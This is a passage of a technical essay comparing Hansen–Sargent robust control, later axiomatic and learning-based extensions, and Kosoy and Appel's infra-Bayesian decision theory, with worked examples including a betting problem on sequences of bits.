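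Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, apply the approach to an investor who is unsure how persistent growth is. The investor fears high persistence when growth is low and low persistence when growth is high. If between 90% and 98% of any deviation in growth survives each quarter, a slump that lowers quarterly growth by 0.1 percentage points eventually reduces consumption by between 1% and 5%. In a boom of the same size, the worst case is a gain of only 1%. The price of uncertainty then varies with the state of the economy, as in the 2010 paper, but without Bayesian learning, because an investor can't use old data to settle a parameter that may have changed since. This explains why misspecification would be permanent more convincingly than impatience did in 2003, but it assumes that people learn nothing about persistence.

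### Axioms for two layers

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci gave this approach an axiomatic basis in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). Let S be the set of structured models, and R(P, Q) the relative entropy of a model P from a structured model Q. In the version closest to Hansen and Sargent's, the decision maker values an action with utility U at

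min over P of {E_P[U] + θ × min over Q in S of R(P, Q)}.

The penalty is zero for any structured model and grows with a model's distance from the nearest one. If θ is infinite, the criterion is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule with S as the ambiguity set. If S contains only the reference model, the criterion is the penalty form of robust control.

The axioms describe two rankings of actions. The first is cautious and incomplete, and places one action above another only when the decision maker is sure of the comparison. The second governs actual choices, so it must be complete, and it must agree with the first wherever the first ranks two actions. When the decision maker isn't sure that an uncertain action is at least as good as a certain payoff, they choose the certain payoff.

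Their criterion also violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence, under which mixing two acts with the same constant never changes their order. At θ = 4, the penalty form values the normal payoff with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 at 0.5, the same as a certain 0.5. Half of that payoff has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 and is worth 0.375, while half of the certain payoff is worth only 0.25. Halving both payoffs makes the uncertain one preferable because the same distortion of the model does less harm but incurs the same entropy penalty. This is reasonable if small stakes are not worth worrying about, but less so if a person's doubts are meant to be about the world, which does not change with the size of their bet.

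The axioms allow any set S and any positive θ, so, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, they do not determine the size of the doubt.

### Fear that depends on how well the models have fitted

Giacomo Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) makes θ respond to the data. His decision maker has a prior over a set of models and updates it by Bayes' rule, but fears that the true model is missing from the set. The decision maker measures this misspecification by how much better an unrestricted model would have explained the observations than the best model in the set. They reduce θ and become more cautious if the difference is large, and become less cautious if it is small.

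Suppose, for example, that the decision maker considers every probability of heads between 40% and 60% for a coin. If the true probability is 50%, some model in the set eventually fits about as well as any model could, and the difference in log likelihood stays close to zero. If the true probability is 70%, the best model in the set is 60%, and the difference grows by about 0.022 per flip. After 1,000 flips it is about 22, which is overwhelming evidence that the set is wrong.

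Long-run behaviour depends on how the decision maker scales this growing difference. If they divide it by the number of flips, it settles at 0.022 when the set is wrong, and they end up with the penalty form of robust control and a stable θ. When the set is right, it settles at zero, and they end up with ordinary expected utility. If they are less tolerant and divide by the square root of the number of flips, the result keeps growing when the set is wrong, so their θ falls towards zero and they end up with the maxmin rule. Lanzani thus derives three standard theories of choice from one learning process, where earlier authors had treated them as fixed features of a person.

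Fear can also rise and fall in cycles, because people's actions affect which data they see. For example, a central bank's model might work well when interest rates change little but badly when they change a lot. While the bank is cautious, its model fits and its fear subsides. It then acts more boldly, sees its forecasts fail, and becomes cautious again. Lanzani argues that such cycles are consistent with evidence on monetary policy, and that the theory also fits how people respond to complicated tax schedules.

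This addresses the criticism of over-caution more directly than a detection-error probability does. Under the standard calibration, a decision maker with fifty years of data is equally afraid whether the reference model has forecast well or badly. Lanzani's decision maker is afraid only if the models have failed to explain something. But a good record is reassuring only about the conditions it covers, so an investor whose model has fitted fifty years of data without a crash would be least afraid just before the first one.

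## The infra-Bayesian answer to pessimism, 2020–2026

When their models explain the data badly, Lanzani's decision maker lowers θ and becomes more cautious about everything the models predict, including what the models predict well. One alternative is to use hypotheses that each specify some features of the environment and leave the rest open. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who study the mathematics of learning agents as part of research on AI safety, began to publish a theory of this kind, called infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, but it weighs the hypotheses against one another with ordinary probabilities.

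They wanted to solve a problem about learning. The strongest guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses in its prior, a condition called realizability. An agent in the real world can't meet this condition, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex, and modeling all this exactly would take more computing power than the agent has.

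A Bayesian learner can fail badly without realizability. For any prior over sequences of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing the digit that the prior, given the digits so far, makes less likely. A Bayesian with that prior who predicts the likelier digit is wrong every time. Adding the sequence to the prior doesn't fix this, because the same construction works against the new prior. Kosoy and Appel therefore aimed for an agent that does well whenever the environment has some simple property it can exploit, even if the agent can't model the rest of the environment.

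### Hypotheses that leave things open

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies a simple version of the problem, in which an agent chooses an action in each round, sees an outcome and receives a reward. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a closed, convex set of distributions and is true if the actual distribution lies in the set in every round. Within the set, the distribution may change from round to round, depend on the whole history, or respond to the agent as an opponent would. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one set may lie inside another.

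Each of these sets is an ambiguity set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, but it is not centred on a reference model. An infra-Bayesian set can specify one feature exactly and leave another unrestricted, whereas a relative-entropy ball contains every sufficiently small departure from its reference model, whichever feature it affects.

One of Kosoy's examples concerns traffic lights. The residents of a neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the third road are constant but unknown. The split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, so every hypothesis leaves it unspecified.

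Suppose the planner has learned that 600 residents drive out each day and 300 drivers use the third road, and that each light must stay red or green for 20 to 60 seconds. By Kosoy's formula for waiting time, lights that change every 20 seconds make drivers wait 100 minutes a day in total, wherever the residents go. A planner who was sure that everyone would choose the beach would give cinema traffic 60-second red lights. The total would then fall to 87.5 minutes if the forecast was right, but rise to 262.5 minutes if everyone went to the cinema. No setting guarantees a total below 100 minutes, so the maxmin rule selects the lights that change every 20 seconds.

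### Averaging over hypotheses

The planner also has to learn the 600 and the 300, and worst-case reasoning plays no part in that. The agent gives each hypothesis i a prior weight ζᵢ, with the weights summing to one, and chooses the policy that maximises

Σ ζᵢ × min over μ in Ψᵢ of E_μ[U],

where Ψᵢ is the set of models that hypothesis i allows under that policy. The agent finds the lowest expected utility inside each hypothesis and then averages these minima. If every hypothesis contains a single model, the rule is ordinary Bayesian expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, it is the maxmin rule.

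In the earlier choice between a payoff with mean 1 and a certain zero, an infra-Bayesian agent might give a weight of 0.9 to the reference model and 0.1 to a hypothesis that allows any mean between −4 and 4. It would then value the payoff at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5 and accept it. The maxmin rule applied to all these models together would value the payoff at −4. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses only if it gives the second hypothesis a weight above 0.2.

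Hansen and Sargent's rule with separate penalties for dynamics and hidden states works in the same order. If the hidden-state penalty θ₂ is infinite, their decision maker also averages worst-case values using ordinary probabilities, but an entropy penalty limits the worst cases instead of a set.

The infra-Bayesian rule needs a limit on how large a loss can be. A hypothesis with a weight of only 0.001 that allowed a loss of 10,000 would lower the value of the payoff by 10, and the agent would refuse it. The theory's guarantees therefore assume that rewards lie in a fixed range.

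An infra-Bayesian agent uses prior weights to handle what it has not yet learned, and takes the minimum, or worst case, over what a hypothesis never specifies. A common summary, that the agent starts out expecting the worst about everything and becomes less pessimistic as it learns, is therefore mistaken. Suppose the agent has to guess the flips of a coin. If the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, the agent can hold one hypothesis for each possible bias and spread its prior weights over them. It then learns exactly as a Bayesian would, and is no more pessimistic at the first flip than at the thousandth. If something may change the bias before every flip, a hypothesis that reflects this has to leave each flip open. Under that hypothesis, the agent learns nothing about the next flip even from ten thousand earlier ones, so it remains as pessimistic as it was at the beginning.

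### Utility on the branches that did not occur

After an observation, a decision maker with a set of models could apply Bayes' rule to each model separately, but this discards evidence. If one model gave the observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, the observation is strong evidence against the second. Rescaling each model's remaining probabilities to sum to one erases that difference.

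The agent can preserve the evidence by not rescaling, which leaves the models with total probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. But the model with a total of 0.01 then yields very little utility, and it looks like the worst case only because most of its utility lay in cases that did not occur. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore also records each model's expected utility from those cases.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability model, λ its scale and b the recorded utility. The value of a plan with utility g is λE_μ[g] + b. Let L equal one on the observed branch and zero elsewhere. The update is then

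(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

The infra-Bayesian update removes the unobserved branches from the model and adds their expected utility to the constant term b. The agent then rescales the whole set at once so that a guaranteed utility of zero is valued at zero and a guaranteed utility of one at one.

A small game shows why b matters. A player sees a fair coin land, then says "heads" or "tails". Under model A, the player wins 1 for naming the side that came up and nothing otherwise. Under model B, the player wins 1 for saying "tails" after heads and nothing for saying "heads". After tails, they win 0.5 whatever they say. The player has one hypothesis, which contains both models.

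Before the flip, the best fixed plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up, which is worth 0.5 under A and 0.75 under B. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 under A but 0.25 under B. Suppose the coin then lands heads.

| The player says | A, this branch only | B, this branch only | A, with b | B, with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

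A player who considers only the branch they are on finds a worst case of zero for either word and no longer sees a reason to follow the plan. Including b, which is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, gives worst cases of 0.25 and 0.5, so the player says "tails" as planned. (A player who can randomise does better by saying "heads" a quarter of the time after heads, which guarantees 0.625. Without b, they would say it half the time and guarantee only 0.5.)

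Balter and Pelsser avoided such changes of mind by limiting the alternatives separately at each moment. The infra-Bayesian update avoids them without this restriction, but the agent's beliefs after an observation then depend on its utility function and on what it would have done had something else happened.

This dependence extends to the prior weights. After an observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the worst-case expected utility when the observed branch is worth one, minus the worst-case expected utility when that branch is worth zero. For a hypothesis with a single model, this factor is the ordinary likelihood. For a hypothesis that allows any chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.7, the factor after heads is 0.3 if tails would have been worth zero, and 0.7 if tails would have been worth one. Two agents that assign different utilities to tails can therefore update their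 weights differently after the same flip.

A Bayesian would find this at least as strange as two investors fearing opposite errors after seeing the same record. Defenders of the rule can reply that it keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its best initial plan, and that the learning guarantees apply to the plan as a whole. This will not persuade someone who sees no reason to follow their earlier plan, although they could question Bayes' rule on the same grounds.

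### How much is unknowable?

When Kosoy and Appel first presented the theory, one reader found it suspicious to choose policies by their worst case. The reader's own worst case was to die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but they did not plan their life around that. The reply in the same discussion was that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, one of which can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. On this account, infra-Bayesianism assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

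According to the reply, the agent also shouldn't average over everything, because an average requires a probability distribution over complete environments. An agent with limited computing power can only use a distribution over environments simple enough to compute. The real environment isn't among them, so the agent would be certain of something false.

This answers the stroke example, but "unknowable" is too strong. If none of the agent's hypotheses limits the probability of a stroke, the agent will not learn a limit from any number of healthy years. The limit is knowable, and a doctor could supply it, but this agent cannot represent it. The agent assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open, so its caution depends on what the people who wrote them thought to include.

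The agent's choice also depends on whether a danger has its own hypothesis. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to ordinary life and 0.05 to a hypothesis under which a meteor may strike at any moment. If a strike would make every action equally worthless, the meteor hypothesis lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and does not affect the choice. If phoning one's parents would be worth 1 before a strike but lowers the value of ordinary life by 0.01, the agent makes the call, because 0.05 × 1 is more than 0.95 × 0.01. It does not give up a job worth 1 in ordinary life to spend its days on farewells worth 1 before a strike. But if its only hypothesis allowed for either a strike or ordinary life without assigning them probabilities, the strike would always be the worst case, and the agent would choose the farewells.

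The usual argument for having the agent assume the worst about what a hypothesis leaves open, rather than the best or something in between, is that only the worst case gives a guarantee. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can count on at least the lowest expected utility it allows.

### What a learner can guarantee

The agent doesn't know at the start which of its hypotheses are true, so it can't immediately obtain what they guarantee. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure the shortfall by regret. Let f_M(a) be the lowest expected reward that hypothesis M allows for action a. The regret of an algorithm against M over T rounds is

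T × max over a of f_M(a) − E[total reward],

calculated in whichever environment allowed by M makes it largest. If regret is low for every hypothesis in the class, the agent earns almost as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. In the guessing game, for example, the agent might have one hypothesis that leaves every flip open and another under which heads comes up at least 70% of the time. If both are true, low regret means that the agent ends up guessing right about 70% of the time or more.

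Researchers in adversarial learning usually compare an agent with the best fixed action in hindsight, which is a more demanding standard than a guaranteed value. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result that, in some problems with several steps per episode, regret by the hindsight standard must grow exponentially with episode length. Regret against a guaranteed value avoids this growth.

In the 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved that regret over T rounds can be kept proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for a class of problems that includes the traffic lights, so the average shortfall per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof requires each hypothesis to restrict only the expected outcome, through linear equations, and to be describable by a finite list of numbers. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that does not change too steeply. These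 conditions exclude some natural hypotheses, such as the inequality "this action's average reward is at least 0.6". Kosoy reports that when the agent sees only its reward and each hypothesis is an inequality of this kind, even simple examples often have poor bounds.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the data have not ruled out and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It then repeats the best action for that hypothesis until the outcomes rule out some of the remaining hypotheses. If the selected hypothesis is true, the agent earns at least the guaranteed reward. If it is false, either the agent earns that much anyway or the outcomes eventually reveal the error. The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only about what that hypothesis leaves unspecified.

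Appel and Kosoy's bound covers a wider range of problems. Suppose there are K hypotheses, at least one of them true, and a finite number of possible outcomes, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be a small probability of failure that the user chooses. Combining two of their theorems gives, for every true hypothesis,

regret ≤ 2T·D(ε) + √T[2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))] + 2Tδ,

where ε = √(ln(2K/δ)/T).

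The term D(ε) is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient. It measures how much the agent may have to lose per round while a hypothesis remains within ε of the agent's current estimate of the environment. The agent chooses a probability distribution over actions to minimize this loss. Hypotheses further away than ε also count, but with a lower weight. The middle term covers the risk that the estimate overstates rewards, and the last term covers the chance that the estimates fail altogether.

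With a hundred hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/10,000, ε is 0.038. If D(ε) = ε, the bound is about 1,360, or 0.136 per round. With a million rounds and δ = 1/1,000,000, it falls to 0.016 per round. The number of hypotheses matters much less because it affects the bound only through its logarithm. Increasing it from a hundred to a million raises the bound after 10,000 rounds from 0.136 to 0.157 per round.

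The distance in D(ε) is closely related to the detection-error probability. Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, whose square is one minus the expected square root of the likelihood ratio. The same expectation appears in Chernoff's bound on detection errors when α = ½. For two normal distributions whose means differ by w standard deviations, the squared distance is 1 − exp(−w²/8), which for small w is almost exactly the Chernoff rate. Hansen and Sargent use the difficulty of telling models apart to decide which models to guard against, whereas Appel and Kosoy use it to limit how much an agent can lose before it has told its hypotheses apart. The sets inside those hypotheses can be any size.

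The estimate comes from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's probabilities whenever they fall outside the set the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then profit reliably, so the probabilities can't stay far outside the set of a true hypothesis for long.

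An extra bettor profits whenever the market's estimate of the reward is too high. Suppose an action yields a reward of 0.8 and a true hypothesis puts the lower bound at 0.7. An estimate of 0.9 satisfies that bound but is too high, and only the extra bettor corrects it.

Whether an agent can learn at all depends mainly on how fast D(ε) shrinks as ε does. Ignoring the contribution from estimation, regret grows like T^(1/2) if D(ε) is proportional to ε, and like T^(3/4) if it is proportional to √ε. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret to order T^c for any c < 1. This can happen only with infinitely many hypotheses, because with finitely many the agent can consider just the best action for each and use a standard algorithm for adversarial problems, whose regret grows like T^(1/2).

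Appel and Kosoy also applied their method to problems in which each round is an episode of several steps. With S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, their regret bound grows like H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew like H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound is better in the long run, but it grows faster with the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is lower only after about S⁷A episodes, which is a hundred million for ten states and ten actions.

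These results weaken the realizability assumption but still require at least one hypothesis to be true. They also assume that the same actions are available in every round, so they do not cover mistakes that end the game. Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their algorithm is practical to run. It is an open question whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same √T growth in problems with several steps.

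### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues wrote what they call the first proof-of-concept program for an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only problems in which the agent's situation never changes between rounds. The program stores each set as a list of its corners, because the minimum of a linear function over such a set is always at a corner. The update never creates new corners, so the list does not grow as the agent learns. A user can combine models with weights, so that the agent averages over them, or in a set without weights, so that it takes the minimum.

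To check the program, Aryal and colleagues first gave it a single, fully specified weighted mixture. In four problems with two actions each, its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

Aryal and colleagues then tested the infra-Bayesian agent on two gambling arms whose chances of paying 1 could change before every round. The chance was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It can average at most 0.3 less per round than someone who knows the chances in each round, while an agent that always chooses arm 1 can average 0.5 less. They made a Bayesian agent choose arm 1 by giving it a prior concentrated on one extreme case. They acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the experiment shows that a Bayesian needs a prior here, but not that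 a Bayesian with a sensible prior does worse.

The infra-Bayesian agent in this test never switches to arm 1, however often arm 1 pays, because the agent has only one hypothesis. If it also had a hypothesis that arm 1 pays at least 60% of the time, a learning algorithm of the kind Appel and Kosoy study would eventually use that hypothesis.

Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, leaving the smaller prize only when accuracy exceeded 55%. The agent had the rules and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

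The most informative test involves a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also occasionally produces a loss of 1,000, which never happens in a safe world. Both agents have a prior over which arm pays more often. The Bayesian agent also has a prior probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent takes the minimum over safe and risky worlds. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

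| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior makes risky worlds rare. A Bayesian agent with that wrong prior does almost as badly when it explores at random, with a median regret of 595.2.

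That prior is extremely inaccurate, however. The regrets in the table imply that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe, so a pull loses 10 on average in a risky world. A Bayesian who gives a risky world probability q expects 0.7 − 10q from the higher-reward arm and 0.3 from the other, so they avoid the higher-reward arm whenever q is above 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 10% would therefore have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, although that prior is also far from the true 99%.

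When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls, apparently out of 100. The median doesn't reflect the rare risky worlds, where the Bayesian's regret is about 600. Even with these included, the Bayesian's average regret is only about 7, against 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

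The infra-Bayesian agent soon learns which arm pays more often, then avoids it for the rest of the run. The other arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so playing it gives the agent no evidence that the world is safe. A hundred pulls of the arm that pays more often, without a catastrophe, would still favour a safe world by less than 3 to 1. If Aryal and colleagues had given the safe and risky worlds prior weights instead of taking the minimum over them, their agent would have been identical to the Bayesian one. The theory lets a designer choose which uncertainties to average over and which to take the minimum over, but it gives no rule for choosing. In this experiment, that choice accounts for the whole difference between the two agents.

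## The two answers applied to one betting problem

Aryal and colleagues relate infra-Bayesianism to robust reinforcement learning and to other theories that use sets of probabilities, but not to Hansen and Sargent's work. There seems to be no published comparison of the two approaches. The calculations below are therefore original. They apply both approaches to a problem simple enough to work through by hand.

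Every day the next two bits of a long sequence appear, one at an even position and one at an odd position. Before they appear, an agent may buy a ticket on either bit or on both. A ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if its bit is a 1. The even bits are flips of a fair coin, so a ticket on an even bit gains 0.05 on average. Nobody knows anything about the odd bits. They might also be fair or all be 0, or someone might choose them after studying the agent's habits. The agent sees both bits every day whether or not it buys, and it plays for 10,000 days.

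Kosoy and Appel used a similar sequence when they presented their theory in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives "every other bit is a 0" as an example of a property that an agent might learn without learning the rest of its environment.

### A limit that only counts bits

A Hansen–Sargent agent needs a reference model. It has no information about the odd bits, so suppose it treats every bit as fair. A fair bit has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a mean shift of w lowers the chance of a 1 by w/2. The formula for normal shocks, which is a good approximation for long records of bits, puts the worst-case chance of a 1 at p = 0.10 at

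0.5 − 1.28/√T,

where T is the number of bits in the record, counting both positions. The worst-case chance is 0.409 after 200 bits and 0.460 after 1,000. Using the constraint form, the agent buys once this chance exceeds 0.45, which happens at about 657 bits, on day 329. It buys neither ticket before then and both afterwards, because its reference model treats the two positions alike. At p = 0.20 it would start after 283 bits, and at p = 0.05 after 1,082. (The penalty form counts only half of the worst-case loss, so at p = 0.10 the agent would start after about 165 bits.)

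If the odd bits are fair, waiting costs the agent only about 33 over the 10,000 days. If they are all 0, the agent loses 0.45 a day on odd tickets from day 330 and wins back only 0.05 of that on even tickets.

By day 330 the agent has seen 329 odd bits, all 0s. A fair coin would produce such a run about once in 10^99 attempts. The agent buys anyway, because the calibration depends only on the number of bits recorded, not their values.

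The calibration rules out the true model on the third day. A test between fair odd bits and all-zero odd bits can go wrong only if the fair bits come up all zeros. After n odd bits, the detection-error probability p is therefore half of 1/2ⁿ. This is 0.125 after two bits and 0.0625 after three, which is below the limit of 0.10.

### Two hypotheses and a loss limit

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is that the even bits are fair, with no assumption about the odd bits. Hypothesis B is that all bits are fair. If A is true, the agent can guarantee an average of 0.05 a day by buying only even tickets. If B is also true, it can expect 0.10 a day by buying both even and odd tickets.

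The agent can nearly achieve both by buying the even ticket every day and buying the odd ticket until its odd tickets have lost a total of 20.

Under A, the agent can lose at most 20.40 on odd tickets. The running total is always a multiple of 0.05, so it is at worst −19.95 just before the agent stops, and the agent can lose another 0.45 on the next ticket. Over 10,000 days, this averages about 0.002 a day.

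Under B, the risk is that bad luck makes the agent stop buying a favourable ticket. Let r be the positive number that satisfies

½exp(−0.55r) + ½exp(0.45r) = 1,

which is about 0.403, and let S be the agent's running total on odd tickets. If the bits are fair, buying another ticket leaves the expected value of exp(−rS) unchanged. This quantity starts at one and is never negative, and it is at least exp(20r) if the agent reaches its limit. The chance of ever reaching the limit is therefore at most exp(−20r), or about 0.0003. Stopping forgoes at most 500 in expected winnings, so the expected cost of stopping wrongly is about 0.16 over the whole period.

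The table shows the average total winnings of each agent over 10,000 days.

| Odd bits | Hansen–Sargent agent | Infra-Bayesian agent with loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 967 | 1,000 |
| All 1 | 5,803 | 6,000 |
| All 0 | −3,868 | 480 |
| Fair for 5,000 days, then all 0 | −1,533 | 480 |

The policy illustrates the infra-Bayesian guarantee but is not the exact optimum, which depends on the prior weights. A limit of 10 would halve the possible loss under A but raise the chance of stopping wrongly under B to almost 2%. If the agent gives the two hypotheses equal weight, the best limit for a policy of this kind is about 13. The agent might do slightly better by randomising, buying odd tickets less often as its losses grow.

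A longer game also lowers the weight on B needed to justify buying odd tickets. An agent playing for one day would buy the odd ticket only if it gave B a weight above 90%, because it would risk 0.45 to gain 0.05. Over 10,000 days, the loss-limit policy risks about 20 to gain about 500, so it is better than never buying odd tickets if the weight on B is above 4%.

In the last row of the table, the agent wins about 250 on odd tickets and then loses it all, along with its allowance of 20. This is consistent with the guarantees, because A guarantees only 0.05 a day and B is false. An agent that also had the hypothesis "fair until day 5,000, then open" would have a guarantee of 750 to meet. It could come close by stopping once its total fell 30 below its peak. If the bits were fair throughout, it would stop wrongly in about one game in a thousand.

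### Replacing the reference model

An economist would correctly object that nobody who had seen 329 zeros would keep a reference model in which the odd bits are fair. Changing the model removes most of the difference between the agents in that case. If the Hansen–Sargent agent switches to a model in which the odd bits are always 0, it considers only even tickets. Only even bits are evidence about those tickets, so the agent waits until it has seen 657 even bits. It then wins 0.05 a day, for a total of about 467, almost as much as the infra-Bayesian agent's 480.

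The calibration does not include this step, but Epstein and Schneider's likelihood test could supply it. With their cutoff at 1/27, five zeros in a row at the start would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the odd bits are fair in favour of the hypothesis that they are all zero.

Revising the model does not help against an opponent who knows how the agent revises it. Suppose the agent re-estimates the frequency of 1s among the odd bits every day and allows for error at p = 0.10. The opponent makes the odd bit 0 whenever the agent buys a ticket on it and 1 otherwise. The observed frequency stays near the level at which the agent is just willing to buy, about 0.46 by the end. The agent buys a losing ticket on more than half the days and loses about 2,400. A Bayesian who assumes that the odd bits have a fixed but unknown frequency of 1s loses slightly more. The agent with the loss limit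 stops after losing about 20, whatever the opponent does.

Such opponents are plausible. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, an AI system manages an investment portfolio while other traders learn from its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

Lanzani comes closest to applying both standards to a Hansen–Sargent agent. He asks for a rule that is both safe and consistent. A safe rule has a long-run average payoff almost as high as the agent could guarantee against every possible outcome. A consistent rule does almost as well as the best action if one of the agent's models is nearly right. In the ticket problem, nearly achieving A's guarantee is a stronger form of safety, and nearly achieving B's is a form of consistency. Lanzani notes that neither ordinary expected utility nor the original Hansen–Sargent rule meets both requirements.

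In his example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The agent thinks the coin lands heads either 90% or 40% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. The 40% model fits better, with a relative entropy of 0.08 compared with 0.31, so a Bayesian comes to believe it. The Bayesian then bets on tails forever and loses an average of 0.2 per flip.

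Lanzani's agent sets its penalty parameter θ to a constant c divided by its best model's average shortfall in log likelihood. In the coin example, this average settles at 0.08. The agent stays out of the bet once θ is below about 2.5, so any c below 0.2 protects it.

The same rule works less well for the tickets. In the penalty form, a ticket on a fair bit becomes worthless when 1/θ equals the r of the loss-limit calculation, so the threshold for θ is again about 2.5. If the odd bits are nearly all 0, an agent whose only model has fair bits falls short by about 0.69 a day, so it refuses odd tickets if c is below about 1.7. But since it has only one θ, it also refuses even tickets, although its model predicts the even bits well. It earns nothing, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent averages 0.048 a day. Earning nothing still meets Lanzani's safety requirement, because an agent that must allow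 for every outcome can guarantee only zero. The two examples also need different values of c, and Lanzani doesn't claim that one value works for every problem.

### What the agents assume

The Hansen–Sargent agent starts with a reference model and a value of p, and must decide which observations count towards T. The infra-Bayesian agent needs a list of hypotheses with prior weights, a limit on how much a ticket can lose, and some idea of how long the game will last.

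The Hansen–Sargent agent becomes less pessimistic about every bit as it gets more data. After 10,000 days, its worst-case chance of a 1 rises to 0.491. Hypothesis A remains as pessimistic as on the first day. If the odd bits look fair, the infra-Bayesian agent keeps buying tickets on them because its past winnings can cover a loss.

If the reference model is wrong, the Hansen–Sargent agent still has the penalty form's guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as the error grows. The worst case after 1,000 bits corresponds to θ of about 6.2. Under any alternative with relative entropy e per bit, a ticket is worth at least 0.03 − 6.2e on average. This bound is reassuring if the true chance of a 1 is 0.48. If the bit is always 0, e is 0.69 and the bound is −4.2, which is useless because a ticket cannot lose more than 0.45.

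The infra-Bayesian agent is just as exposed to losses when all its hypotheses are wrong. The even bits are fair under both A and B, and the policy puts no limit on losses from even tickets. If the even bits were all 0, the agent would lose 4,500 on them.

The agent could protect itself by adding a third hypothesis that leaves both kinds of bit open, and a loss limit of 20 on even tickets too. The two limits together would cost at most 0.004 a day. No sequence could contradict the third hypothesis, so at least one hypothesis would always be true. However, this protection guarantees only the zero that the agent gets by refusing every ticket. A central bank would not have even that guarantee, because it cannot refuse to take part.

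The ticket problem also favours infra-Bayesianism, because it separates what the agent knows completely from what it does not know at all. Suppose instead that every bit comes from a roughly fair coin that nobody has tested carefully. An infra-Bayesian could use the hypothesis that each chance lies between 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, but the theory does not determine how large d should be. With a detection-error probability of 0.10 and a record of 1,000 bits, d would be about 0.04. The infra-Bayesian could instead give prior weights to many values of d, but would then have to choose the weights.

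### Bits that only a buyer sees

Now suppose the agent sees a bit only if it has bought the ticket for it. A Hansen–Sargent agent that starts with fewer than 657 bits buys no tickets and so sees no new bits. T therefore never grows, and the agent never starts buying. An agent that starts with 657 bits buys both tickets every day. If all the bits are fair, it can end up about 1,000 better off than an agent that starts with 656.

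Refusal prevents learning here because the agent, like the decision maker of Anderson and colleagues, doesn't consider what it might learn from new data. An agent that valued information might make a different choice. Starting from 200 bits, it would need 457 more to reach 657. Buying the tickets would lose about 19 in the worst case and gain about 23 if the bits are fair, and the agent could then profit from both tickets for the rest of the game.

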